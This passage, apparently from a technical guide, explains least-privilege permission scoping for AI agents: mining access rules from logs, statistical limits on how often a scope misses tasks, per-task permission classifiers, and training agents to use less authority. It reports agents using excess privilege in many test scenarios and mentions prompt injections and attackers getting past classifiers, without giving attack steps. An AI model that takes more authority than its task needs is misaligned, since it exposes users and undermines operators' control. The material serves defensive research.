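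The minimum cut evaluates h and i together because the exchange tickets connect to both. But varying *p* can still miss the lightest scope that meets a coverage target. For example, granting h and i is the lightest way to cover 30 of the new tickets, but no value of *p* produces that answer. The pair is worth granting only if *p* is below 7.5, and at any such value j is worth granting too. An organisation with a firm coverage target should therefore vary *p* to find good candidates and then check the scopes between them.

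Combination bans also need extra work, because the network can represent a task's need for two permissions together but not the added danger of granting both. To ban holding c and f together, the shop can solve the problem once without c and once without f, then keep the result with the lower total. On the original 200 tasks with *p* = 1, the best scope without the ban includes both permissions and has a total of 13. With the ban, the best scope is {a, b, c, d, e}, with a total of 14. Ten banned pairs could require about a thousand runs, which is still feasible.

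### From exact records to general rules

The calculation so far assumes a fixed list of permissions, but a log records specific actions, such as the agent reading order 20417 for a particular customer. A policy that allowed only the order numbers in the log would cover every past task but refuse any order not in it. Someone therefore has to write a more general rule that also allows requests nobody has made yet. A broader rule leads to fewer refusals but exposes more.

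A rule can cover future tickets by using a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any text. The rule "204*" would allow access to every order whose number begins with 204, including the orders of customers who never wrote in. A rule can also use attributes, which are facts about the request, such as who is asking, what they want to reach and when. The rule "the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket" is better than the wildcard because it covers future tickets whatever the order number and blocks access to other customers' orders. It works only if the log records who wrote the ticket and who owns the order.

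The log doesn't always show which rule is right. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) tested whether a language model could propose access rules from logs when the researchers knew the nine true rules behind them. In one run on a general IT dataset, the model recovered eight exactly. It missed the ninth because a broader rule fitted the same 54 log entries equally well. The broader rule then allowed a request that the true policy would have refused. Better analysis of the same log could not have shown which rule was right, because that required a record of a refusal or a person who knew the rule's purpose.

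### Mining rules from audit logs

This problem arose in cloud computing before it arose for agents, and cloud audit logs provide the best large-scale evidence. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) used 4.7 million Amazon Web Services (AWS) events from 38 users at a software company over 16 months. The company had let its users do everything, so refusals had not distorted the log.

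Their algorithm takes the log from an observation period, such as 30 days, and looks for combinations of attribute values that often occur together, such as a particular user, service and location. Each combination becomes a candidate rule with the score

score = (newly covered entries / entries still uncovered) + ω × (1 − unneeded combinations allowed / all valid combinations)

The algorithm adds the rule with the highest score to the policy, removes the log entries that rule covers, and repeats until no entries are left. As with *p* above, a higher weight ω favours narrower rules. But the algorithm always covers the whole log, including rare events, so ω affects only how far the rules extend beyond the log.

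To test a policy, Sanders and Yue applied it to an operation period immediately after the observation period. They calculated two rates from four counts:

- TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of events in the operation period that the policy allowed. TP counts the allowed events and FN the refused ones, so a low TPR means under-privilege.
- FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of unused combinations that the policy left open. FP counts those it allowed and TN those it refused, so a high FPR means over-privilege.

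They kept the periods in order because people change jobs, and a random split would let the algorithm train on records later than the ones it is tested on. An agent's operator should also split the records by time, since the agent's tasks and tools change too.

For comparison, they used role-based policies from the simplest method in Sanders and Yue's *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (2018), which grants the permissions used during the observation period. This is close to taking the union. They varied ω for the attribute-based policies and the length of the observation period for the role-based ones, then plotted TPR against FPR. The area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect policy and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.9973 for the attribute-based policies and 0.9269 for the role-based ones. With 30 days of logs, the attribute-based policies allowed more of what users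 needed than the role-based ones did with 120 days.

More history did not always help. In a separate test with fewer attributes, the area rose from 0.9963 with 7 days of logs to 0.9993 with 30, then fell to 0.9987 with 60. With longer periods, users tended to get more of the access they needed, but more unused access also stayed open.

These scores look better than they are. The main comparison had between 1.5 and 8.6 billion valid combinations, so an FPR of 1% would leave at least 15 million unneeded ones open. The FPR also counts reading a file and deleting it as equally bad. The TPR counts every event, so a policy can refuse a rare but essential action with little effect on its score. The shop's severity weights would fix the equal weighting of reads and deletions, and counting tasks instead of calls would make refusals of rare but essential actions affect the score more.

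Sanders and Yue left out events generated by software because they were so regular that it was easy to derive a tight policy from them. An agent is software too, but its calls vary with what customers write, so Sanders and Yue's results for human users are probably the better guide to agents.

### Tightening a policy that already exists

Most organisations start with a policy that is too broad. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes IAM-PolicyRefiner, an Amazon tool that narrows such a policy. It considers only small edits to the original and looks for the least permissive result that still allows every request in a log of past requests. The edited policy keeps the same structure, so an administrator can compare the two line by line. Allowing only small edits also rules out a policy that just lists the logged requests,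 which would be the tightest option but would deny new ones.

In their example, an instructor gives teaching assistants access to student work. The original policy allows any read operation on any file in the course folder. The log shows only one kind of read, always on files in the "fall" subfolder, so the tool narrows the policy to that operation and subfolder. For a text field such as a file path, the tool usually keeps the longest prefix that all the logged values share and adds a wildcard after it. Sometimes no single pattern is tightest. The values "aa" and "aaa" fit both "begins with aa" and "ends with aa", and neither pattern is tighter than the other, so the designers have to choose one kind of pattern in advance.

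D'Antoni and colleagues tested the tool on 11 roles from four AWS accounts that coworkers had volunteered, with three months of logs for each role. On average, it removed 76% of the permitted actions, and in one role it cut 726 actions to 20. They then gave it only the first part of each log and checked what share of the requests in the full log each new policy allowed. With the first 5% of the log, six of the 11 policies allowed every request, and with the first half, all of them did. One role did much worse, with only 62% of requests allowed when the tool was given the first 10%. In the roles that needed more data, the early entries often recorded a setup phase and the later ones recorded different work.

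This is encouraging, but cloud roles often serve repetitive work, and a support agent's tickets are probably less predictable. The tool also has the same weakness as the union, because it must allow every logged request. If one assistant had opened a single file in a "spring" subfolder, the longest shared beginning would have shrunk to the course folder, and the refined policy would have reopened everything in it. So an odd request can widen a wildcard more than a list, where it adds only one entry. It makes sense to set odd requests aside for a person to review before running such a tool.

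The way a tool generalises can also make a policy useless. In a second version, D'Antoni and colleagues generated a rule to forbid actions that nobody had used for 180 days. The names of unused actions from different services shared no prefix, so the only pattern that covered them all was a bare wildcard, which forbade everything. When they switched to lists of exact names, the tool reduced the permitted actions by 57% on average across six roles.

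### Learning policies from agents' own runs

In 2026, several research groups began applying these ideas to agent traces, which are records of an agent's tool calls and their results. For *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) collected 60 harmless runs from each of two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. Their system groups similar tool inputs and turns each group into a text pattern, using a language model to merge draft patterns. It also records limits such as working hours and processing time, and the order in which the agent calls its tools. At run time, it flags or blocks calls that don't fit.

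The system wrongly refused 8 of 80 new harmless runs and missed 2 of 20 new misleading ones. Half of the wrong refusals involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest came from workflows it hadn't seen before. With only 10 training runs, the patterns were so general that they accepted almost any text, while 60 runs produced much tighter ones. Unlike a plain union, which can only grow with more records, a generaliser can become narrower because more examples can reveal a structure that a few do not.

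People still need to check learned patterns carefully. Abaev and colleagues print a policy for a file-reading tool that they say limits the agent to text files in two folders. But the third of the pattern's three alternatives matches any path without spaces, so the policy as printed would let the agent read a text file in any folder. Testing a few paths that the rule should refuse would have exposed the problem.

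Traces can also record where the agent got a value, which ordinary cloud logs don't. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) records whether each argument of a call came from the user's request, a trusted source or material that an outsider could have written. For the shop, this could distinguish a refund on the order named in the ticket from a refund to an account number in an email attachment, even though both use permission d. In the paper's tests on two public benchmarks, the system allowed 95.1% of harmless runs and blocked 94.3% of prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded. The agent itself reports where its values came from, so this information isn't fully reliable, and the system also uses other checks.

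Researchers disagree about how much of the work a language model can do. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) found that the models performed too erratically to write large access policies unsupervised. *Generation, Not Selection* reports better results. In five runs on its IT dataset, the model's rules wrongly allowed at most 0.8% of the test requests they should have refused, compared with 5–15% for a conventional method that starts from single log entries and broadens them. The tests had known correct answers, which an organisation working from its own logs doesn't have.

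Two recent systems therefore let the model propose rules but leave the decision to ordinary software. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules from tool descriptions, harmless runs and attacks that got through. The harmless runs reveal rules that are too strict, and the attacks reveal missing conditions. Before anyone deploys the new policy, a formal checker must confirm that it can't violate a set of fixed security requirements. *VEPA* (2026) also replays past cases after each proposed change, to check that fixing a new failure doesn't break something that already worked. For the shop, a fixed requirement might be that the agent never refunds an order unless it belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket. A person still has to write that requirement, because a log of successful refunds doesn't show whether refunding a stranger's order would have been wrong.

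## Estimating how often future tasks will fall outside the scope

The scope {a, b, c, d, e} covers 97.5% of the shop's past tasks, but its coverage of next month's tasks will probably be a little lower, because the shop chose it for how well it covered the past ones. The share of future tasks that a scope doesn't cover is its miss rate. The shop needs a rough estimate of this rate because every uncovered task either goes to a person or fails.

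All the methods below assume that future tasks come from the same source as past ones and arrive independently. Real tickets don't quite meet these assumptions, since one broken-down delivery van can produce twenty complaints in a day. An attacker who chooses requests to serve his own aims violates them entirely. The results therefore describe ordinary demand under conditions like those in which the shop collected its records.

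### Permissions that have not come up yet

The union of all past required sets covers every past task, so counting its misses on those tasks gives an estimate of zero, which is too low. For a better estimate, the shop can remove each record in turn and check whether the union of the other 199 covers the removed task. The union covers every removed task except the account deletion, since no other task needed g. Each removed record stands in for a future task, so about 1 in 200 future tasks, or 0.5%, will need a permission that the union of all past required sets lacks.

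The Good–Turing estimate is a shortcut for predicting how many new permissions the next task will need. It is the number of permissions that appear in exactly one record, divided by the number of records. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) gives a short derivation for records that can each contain several items. Suppose a share *p* of tasks needs some permission. The chance that *n* records all lack it and the next task needs it is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in *n* + 1 records is *n* + 1 times as large, or (*n* + 1)*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Summing over all permissions shows that the expected number of new permissions in the next task equals the expected number seen exactly once in *n* + 1 records, divided by *n* + 1. With 200 records, using *n* instead makes almost no difference.

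The shortcut can overestimate the share of uncovered tasks because it counts permissions. If the deletion had needed two permissions that no other task used, the shortcut would give 2/200, but leaving out one record at a time would still find only one uncovered task. Counting required sets instead estimates how often a task will need a new combination of permissions. Two sets, {a, c, g} and {a, b, c, d, e}, occur only once, so about 1% of future tasks will need a combination the shop hasn't seen. Some of those tasks will use only permissions already in the union, and the agent can handle them unless a combination ban applies.

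The 0.5% is an estimate, not a bound. If one ticket in 200 is a deletion on average, a sample of 200 will contain no deletions about 37% of the time. The union would then lack g, and the estimate would be zero unless some other permission appeared exactly once, even though the true miss rate was at least 0.5%.

Guaranteed limits are far higher. The formula in Ayed and colleagues gives the shop an upper limit of about 17% at 95% confidence, meaning that the formula would give too low a limit for at most 5% of the samples the shop might have drawn. It assumes that permissions occur independently, which the shop's don't. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a more general formula as a baseline for estimating how often an AI system will fail in ways that testers haven't seen. This formula adds (1 + √2)√(ln(4/δ)/*n*) to the Good–Turing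 estimate, where δ is the tolerated chance of being wrong. With δ at 5%, it gives a limit of about 37% for the shop's required sets.

These limits are so loose partly because they allow for any number of rare items. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) proves that, without further assumptions, no estimator can reliably get the *relative* size of the unseen part right, however much data it has. So 0.5% is good enough for planning the support desk's workload, but not as a guarantee to an auditor.

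### A guarantee for a scope that covers every record

The shop can do much better if it fixed its list of seven permissions before looking at the records. There are then only 2⁷ = 128 possible scopes. Take any one of them whose miss rate is above ε. The chance that it nevertheless covers all 200 records is at most (1 − ε)²⁰⁰, which is less than e^(−200ε). The chance that any of the 128 scopes is this misleading is at most 128 times as large. Setting that to 5% gives

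128 · e^(−200ε) = 0.05, so ε = (7 ln 2 + ln 20) / 200 ≈ 3.9%

With 95% confidence, any scope that covers all 200 records will miss at most 3.9% of future tasks, however the shop chose it. The 3.9% limit includes tasks that need something outside the list, because they count as misses for every scope.

A longer list of permissions raises the limit. With 30 permissions instead of seven, the limit is 11.9%, and with 300 it exceeds 100% and is useless. This is another reason not to split permissions more finely than necessary. The argument also fails if the shop adds a permission to the list whenever a ticket needs something new, because the 128 candidates were then not fixed in advance.

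Taking the union is one of the oldest procedures in learning theory. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, showed that a machine can learn a class of rules that includes conjunctions, which are conditions joined by "and", from a reasonable number of examples in a reasonable time. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, counts Valiant's paper among the key works that gave rise to the field. A scope is a conjunction because it covers a task if the task doesn't need f *and* doesn't need g, and so on for every permission outside the scope. The learner begins with a ban on every permission and strikes out each ban that a past task contradicts. The remaining bans cover exactly the permissions outside the union. The learner needs only examples of legitimate tasks. It can refuse a legitimate task, but it is guaranteed never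 to allow more than legitimate tasks require only if every record is legitimate and correctly labelled.

Valiant also bounds the miss rate without counting the possible scopes. While the current union misses more than a share ε of tasks, each new record has more than an ε chance of adding a permission. If tasks only ever use seven permissions, this can happen at most seven times, so a long run of records will very probably push the miss rate below ε. For 200 records, his formula gives a limit of about 9.4% at 91% confidence. This is looser than 3.9%, but it depends on the number of permissions tasks ever use, not the number in the catalogue. That is a big advantage for an agent connected to a service with thousands of permissions, though the shop would have to guess how many its tasks will ever use.

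*Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) offers a newer method that removes the guess. It builds on the scenario approach, which uses observed cases to make decisions with a guaranteed limit on the risk of failing in new ones. The bound depends on how many records it takes to reconstruct the result. The shop can rebuild its whole union from three records: the deletion, one export, and the ticket that needed both a refund and a change of address. For three records out of 200, the formula gives a limit of about 5.2% at 95% confidence. That is worse than 3.9%, but it would stay the same with 300 permissions on the list if three records were still enough.

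The method requires that discarding records not needed for the reconstruction doesn't change which records it selects. The union meets this condition if ties are broken by a fixed rule. The condition fails if the shop chooses a scope by weighing the drawbacks of granting permissions against uncovered tasks, because discarding the 24 ordinary refunds would make d no longer worth granting. *Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) has since shown that, under the same condition, the safety margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, as fast as it would if nobody had used the data to choose anything. This result concerns large samples and doesn't by itself make the limit for 200 records much smaller.

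### A scope that leaves some tasks uncovered

The shop's preferred scope, {a, b, c, d, e}, missed five of the 200 past tasks, so the 3.9% bound doesn't apply to it. Hoeffding's inequality covers this case. For one scope fixed in advance, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds the observed one by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). Multiplying by 128 again and solving for ε gives

5/200 + √((7 ln 2 + ln 20) / 400) ≈ 2.5% + 14.0% = 16.5%

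A limit of 16.5% is hardly useful for a scope that missed 2.5%. The limit is this high partly because Hoeffding's inequality adds the same margin for rare events as for common ones. The exact binomial calculation, usually called Clopper–Pearson, finds the highest miss rate at which five or fewer misses in 200 would not be too unlikely. With the same correction for 128 scopes, it gives a limit of 8.6%.

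Suppose the shop instead tests the finished scope on 200 new tickets and again finds five uncovered. Because it is now testing one scope rather than 128, it needs no allowance for the search, and the Clopper–Pearson limit is 5.2%. Even splitting the original records in half works fairly well. If the shop had chosen the same scope using 100 records and found three of the other 100 uncovered, the limit would be 7.6%.

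| Evidence for {a, b, c, d, e} | Upper limit on miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 of the 200 records used to choose it, Hoeffding | 16.5% |
| 5 of the 200 records used to choose it, exact binomial | 8.6% |
| 3 of 100 records held out from the choice | 7.6% |
| 5 of 200 new records | 5.2% |

Testing a scope on held-out records is more useful than working out a more sophisticated bound. It is also easier to explain to a manager, and it works just as well for rules with wildcards or patterns, where nobody can count the possible scopes. The held-out records stay useful only while the shop doesn't use them to choose the scope. If the shop looks at the five misses, adds a permission to fix them and reports the new result on the same 200 tickets, it is again judging a scope on the data that shaped it.

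The same formulas give the number of records needed for a given guarantee. The table is for the best case, in which the scope covers every record.

| Miss rate to rule out | New records, scope already fixed | Same records used to choose, 7 permissions | Same records used to choose, 30 permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 157 | 476 |
| 1% | 299 | 785 | 2,379 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,848 | 23,790 |

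### Splitting by date, and how far back to go

The simplest way to hold out records is to shuffle them and set half aside, but a split by date, like the one Sanders and Yue used, gives a more realistic test.

Suppose all four exports arrived in the last two weeks, after people read in a newspaper that they could ask for their data. In a random split, the chance that all four land in the test half is only about 6%. Otherwise, at least one export is in the half used for choosing, so the union includes f and the test finds no uncovered tasks. In a split by date, the older half contains no exports, so the union lacks f and the test finds four uncovered tasks in 100. The split by date gives the more realistic result because it shows what would have happened to a shop that set its scope before the article appeared.

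Random splitting also separates tickets that belong together. If a customer writes five times about the same order, some of her messages will end up on each side, and the test will partly repeat the data used to choose the scope. Counting her messages as five independent tasks makes the sample look larger than it is. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its own tests, where several values from the same agent run may be correlated. The shop can keep all tickets about one order on the same side and count them once.

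If splitting the tasks by date gives a much higher miss rate than splitting them at random, the mix of tasks has probably changed, and the limits in the tables no longer hold exactly. The newer half is still the best available guide to next month's tasks.

How far back the records should go depends on how fast the work changes. A long window reduces the effect of chance but includes tasks from before the last price change or software update. Sanders and Yue found in their cloud logs that more history doesn't always help. The shop can therefore try windows of one, three, six and twelve months that all end on the same date, and test each resulting scope on the tickets that came afterwards. If the longer windows do no better, a shorter one is enough. Comparing four scopes on the same test set slightly raises the upper limit on the best scope's miss rate. With five misses in 200, it rises from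 5.2% to about 6.3%.

Seasonal work is an exception, so the shop should add last January's returns to a short window, or at least have someone look through them. The test period should be about as long as the shop plans to keep the scope unchanged, since a scope that works for a week may not work for six months.

### Setting the scope to meet a target

So far the shop has chosen a scope and then estimated its miss rate. Conformal risk control works the other way round, starting from a target rate. The shop lines up scopes in advance so that each contains the one before, for example {a, b, c}, then with e added, then d, then f, then g. It picks the smallest one for which

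(uncovered records + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

With a target of 3%, {a, b, c, e} fails at 31/201, or 15.4%, and {a, b, c, d, e} passes at 6/201, or just under 3%. The next task is equally likely to be any of the 201 tasks, counting itself, so if at most six of them are uncovered, the chance that it is one of those is at most 6/201. The shop can't see the next task yet, so it adds 1 to the number of uncovered tasks, as if the next task were uncovered.

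The 3% figure is lower than 5.2% but is a weaker guarantee. It limits only the average miss rate over all the samples of 200 that the shop might have drawn, and the one it did draw may be unlucky. The order of the scopes also has to come from older records or judgement, not from the 200 being counted. And the scopes must be nested, so that each wider scope covers every task the narrower ones cover. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows how the standard guarantee depends on this condition and develops weaker guarantees for cases without it.

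Researchers have recently begun to use the method on agents. By August 2026, at least three papers had applied conformal prediction, the broader family of methods, to monitoring agents for safety or had come close, although *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from that month, states that nobody had yet done so. *CORA* (2026) limits the rate of harmful actions by agents that operate mobile apps. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses completed runs to set the point at which an agent should stop or ask a human. Rahman and colleagues set limits for the separate arguments of a tool call. In September, *CRC-Router* (2026) applied the method to deciding which findings a medical system may accept without a human. These systems all set a threshold on a risk score rather than choosing a list of permissions, but the same arithmetic applies to nested scopes.

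### Why counting cannot settle rare and severe tasks

An average over all tasks can hide a complete failure on a rare kind of task. The scope {a, b, c, d, e} covers 97.5% of past tasks but none of the four exports. Rahman and colleagues found the same effect when they examined arguments that an attacker's text might have changed. Arguments that determine where an action goes, such as an email's recipient, made up about 12% of the total. A 1% limit on the average over all arguments could therefore permit violations in about 8% of these destination arguments. In one benchmark, a system that controlled only the average kept overall violations to 2.9% but let through every attacked destination argument.

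Rahman and colleagues address this by setting a separate limit for each kind of argument. But with *n* records of a kind, the formula above cannot certify a rate below 1/(*n* + 1), even if there are no failures. A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 records. They had at most 22 for credentials and had to pool these with other rare, high-risk arguments. The shop has only one deletion and four exports, so its limits for these could be no lower than 50% and 20%.

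Even the frequency of deletions is mostly unknown. One case in 200 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.01% to 2.75% for the true rate. At 800 tickets a year, that is between one deletion a decade and 22 a year. To show that some kind of task comes up less than once in 10,000 tickets, the shop would need about 30,000 records without a case, or 37 years of tickets.

More records would narrow the range, but they would still measure only how often customers need a deletion, not how often the agent would delete the wrong account if it held g, or how much harm that would do. The count does put an upper limit on the extra work that withholding g would create. Even at 22 deletions a year, a person would handle about two a month, which is very little work compared with the harm of one wrongly deleted account. The shop can therefore keep g out of the agent's scope without knowing the true rate.

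## Setting the scope anew for each task

If the shop's agent has the standing scope {a, b, c, d, e}, it can issue refunds and redirect parcels even while it answers a question about delivery times. A task scope avoids this. When a ticket arrives, a program outside the agent reads it, predicts the required set and issues credentials for only those permissions. The credentials expire when the ticket closes. With perfect predictions, the agent would hold an average weight of 4.9 instead of 9. It could also handle exports and deletions, because f and g would be available only during the five tickets that need them.

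*Task-Based Authorization*, a guide to the authorization tool OpenFGA, describes agents that start with no permissions. An agent that has to create a ticket in one project gets permission to create tickets in that project only. Because an agent's task arrives as text, software can work out the necessary permissions in about a second, but it's still unclear how often it does so correctly.

### Predicting the required set from the task's text

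*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. It uses 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. A language model generated the tasks and their labels from the company's policy document. Each label lists which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Four of the permissions have a severity weight of 3, eight have 2 and three have 1, so an agent with all 15 has a total weight of 31.

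In Noyan's design, an agent gets a permission only if three layers allow it:

- The role limit is a fixed set of permissions for each department.
- The classifier is a model that reads the task and gives each permission a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the task is to need it.
- The combination rules remove one of two permissions that would be dangerous together.

Noyan's main classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Training it on 500 of the tasks took about 14 minutes on one graphics card. For comparison, Noyan gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, the list of permissions and six worked examples (few-shot prompting). Both models predicted the permissions for the remaining 100 tasks.

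### Risk-tiered thresholds

A classifier's scores become grants only when someone sets a threshold. Noyan uses risk-tiered thresholds, so a more severe permission needs a higher score. With thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, a permission of weight 3 needs a score of at least 0.7, while 0.3 is enough for one of weight 1. If a vague ticket in the shop gave the data export (f) a score of 0.6, a single threshold of 0.5 would grant it, but the tiered thresholds would not.

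The reasoning behind this is simple. Suppose a task needs a permission with probability *p*. Let *h* be the cost of granting the permission when the task doesn't need it, and *u* the cost of withholding it when the task does. Granting it is worthwhile if *pu* > (1 − *p*)*h*, which gives

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *u*)

If the shop uses its severity weights for *h* and sets *u* at 2, the thresholds are 0.6 for weight 3, 0.5 for weight 2 and 0.33 for weight 1. Noyan's threshold of 0.7 implies that an unneeded severe permission is 2.3 times as bad as a missing one.

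This works only if the scores are true probabilities, and Noyan's probably aren't. Most tasks don't need most permissions, so a classifier can do well in training by almost always predicting "not needed". To counter this, Noyan counted needed permissions up to ten times as heavily as unneeded ones, which inflates the scores. A classifier that fitted the tenfold weighting perfectly would score a permission at 0.7 when the task had only a 19% chance of needing it. The shop should therefore choose its thresholds by testing them on held-out records.

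Noyan tried six settings on both models. In the table, "short" is the share of tasks that lost at least one permission they needed, and "excess" is the average weight of the unneeded permissions per task.

| Thresholds for weights 3 / 2 / 1 | RoBERTa short | RoBERTa excess | Haiku short | Haiku excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 27% | 0.42 | 22% | 0.67 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 21% | 0.53 | 14% | 0.91 |
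| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 21% | 0.63 | 11% | 1.12 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 22% | 0.65 | 11% | 1.12 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 18% | 0.72 | 11% | 1.26 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 16% | 0.97 | 10% | 2.88 |

Tiering helps only modestly here. For RoBERTa, 0.8/0.6/0.4 beats a flat 0.5 on both measures, but only one fewer task lost a permission it needed. For Haiku, 0.7/0.5/0.3 gives the same result as a flat 0.5. The choice of model matters more. At 0.7/0.5/0.3, 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed with RoBERTa, compared with 11% with Haiku, but Haiku granted almost twice as much unneeded weight.

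Before running the tests, Noyan set a standard for using such a system to block actions. The system had to withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, which Noyan calculated for each permission and then averaged. No setting met both conditions. Haiku's most permissive setting came closest on withheld permissions, at 10% of tasks, but its precision was only 0.70. Noyan also estimated that replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of rules would raise RoBERTa's precision to 0.94, but 18% of tasks would still lack a permission they needed.

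Noyan concludes that the list of permissions is now a bigger problem than the classifier. The permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the unneeded weight because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan proposes splitting it, which would probably reduce over-grants. The split is less likely to help with the under-grants that kept the system below its standard, since those were spread almost evenly over 12 permissions.

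### What each layer contributed

Noyan then tested the three layers together, using RoBERTa with thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The baseline was an agent that held all 15 permissions for every task.

| Layers in use | Severity weight removed | Tasks short of a permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

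The 84.4% needs to be read together with the 23%, because the measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The extra 0.2 points from the role limits, for example, came from two tasks that each lost a permission they needed. The baseline also makes the system look better, because few firms would give a support agent every permission in the company. For an agent that already had role limits, adding the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining weight.

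After the classifier ran, agents held permissions with an average weight of 4.9 out of 31, of which only 0.5 was unneeded.

The combination rules added nothing. Noyan wrote three of them, which removed:

- web requests from agents that could read the database
- external email from agents that could read the database
- web requests from agents that could read uploaded files.

The two database rules exempted departments whose normal work needs the forbidden pair of permissions. When applied to RoBERTa's output, the rules never triggered at any threshold, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Without the exemptions, they triggered on seven tasks and removed a correctly granted permission in six of them.

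Noyan also tested the rules as a backstop for when an attacker has got past the classifier and the agent falls back on its whole role limit. The rules reduced the weight of three departments' limits by 11.5–13.6%, but also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. The blocked tasks in Data and Analytics needed web requests but no uploaded files, yet they lost web access because every department's role limit includes reading uploaded files.

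Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both halves of the forbidden pair. A rule that blocked one half only after the agent had used the other would have allowed those 56. Noyan recommends this version but hasn't tested it.

### How far to trust these numbers

With only 100 test tasks, chance has a large effect on the results. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13–30% for RoBERTa's 21% and 6–19% for Haiku's 11%. A larger test could therefore show that Haiku comfortably meets the 10% condition or misses it by a wide margin.

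The synthetic data probably makes the job look easier than it is. An independent expert agreed almost perfectly with the labels (κ = 0.967), far above the agreement in the human labelling studies described earlier. This suggests that the task descriptions make it unusually clear what each task needs. Real tickets leave things out, mix several requests together and refer to earlier conversations. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned what each department usually needs instead of how to infer needs from a task description. Noyan suggests testing this by leaving one department out of training.

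One person designed the system, wrote the combination rules from the policy document and ran the evaluation. The labels came from the same document, so it isn't surprising that the rules and labels rarely conflicted. But Noyan committed to a standard in advance, reported that the system did not meet it, and released the data, code and trained model, so anyone can check the results.

Noyan also argues that the classifier can stay small while agents become more capable, because it only reads the task and doesn't have to evaluate the agent's reasoning. This seems right for short, specific tasks. But people tend to give more capable agents broader assignments, and it is much harder to predict which permissions an agent will need for "sort out the March accounts" than for "send Anna the March invoice".

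### Training the agent to use less authority

A developer can also train the agent itself to choose actions that fit the task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, by Alexander Tu and Michael Tu, tested this in August 2026 on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The training system scores every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority:

- changing data
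- executing code
- reaching outside the environment
- reading secrets
- affecting a wide range of things
- leaving changes that outlast the task.

These six scores form the action's authority vector. For a whole run *τ*, the system takes the highest score of each kind, which gives the vector *z*(*τ*). Each task *x* also has a vector *z*req(*x*) that states how much authority is enough. The excess is

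Δ(*τ*, *x*) = max(*z*(*τ*) − *z*req(*x*), 0)

calculated separately for each of the six kinds. Suppose the agent has to read a bug report and suggest a fix. Reading the file produces no excess. If the agent edits the code as well, its score for changing data exceeds the zero that the task requires, and the difference counts against it.

During training, the agent earns most of its reward for completing the task and gathering enough evidence for its answer. It loses reward for excess authority, and more for attempting something serious that the environment has to block. The agent sees all the tools but not *z*req(*x*), so it has to learn from experience how much authority each kind of task justifies.

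Tu and Tu trained the model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. They counted a run as a safe success if the agent completed the task with enough evidence, left everything in the required state and used no excess authority. The share of safe successes rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and the share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. Most of the rise in safe successes came from completing more tasks, since the trained model had 988 more safe successes than the original but only 109 fewer runs with excess authority.

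The 98.5% also comes from the best of three training runs. On a subset of 206 test tasks, the chosen run scored 97.6% and the other two about 86%. Tu and Tu used that subset to choose the run, so someone who repeated the training once would probably get a lower result.

The new habits carried over poorly to unfamiliar settings. In the test by Yang and colleagues, where low-privilege tools fail at first and then recover, the original model used too much privilege in 45.2% of scenarios and the trained one in 45.0%. After 400 further training tasks, half of them modelled on that test, the rate fell to 38.1%, and an explicit instruction to prefer low privilege lowered it to 26.7%. Tu and Tu recommend such training only in addition to external checks. The training could still be useful alongside a task scope, because an agent that attempts fewer unnecessary actions will be refused less often.

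### Writing a policy for each task

Noyan's classifier grants or withholds whole tools, so an agent that needs to send one email can send any email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a narrower policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Ordinary software then blocks any call that no rule allows.

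The permissions a task requires aren't always clear at the start. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post to Slack.

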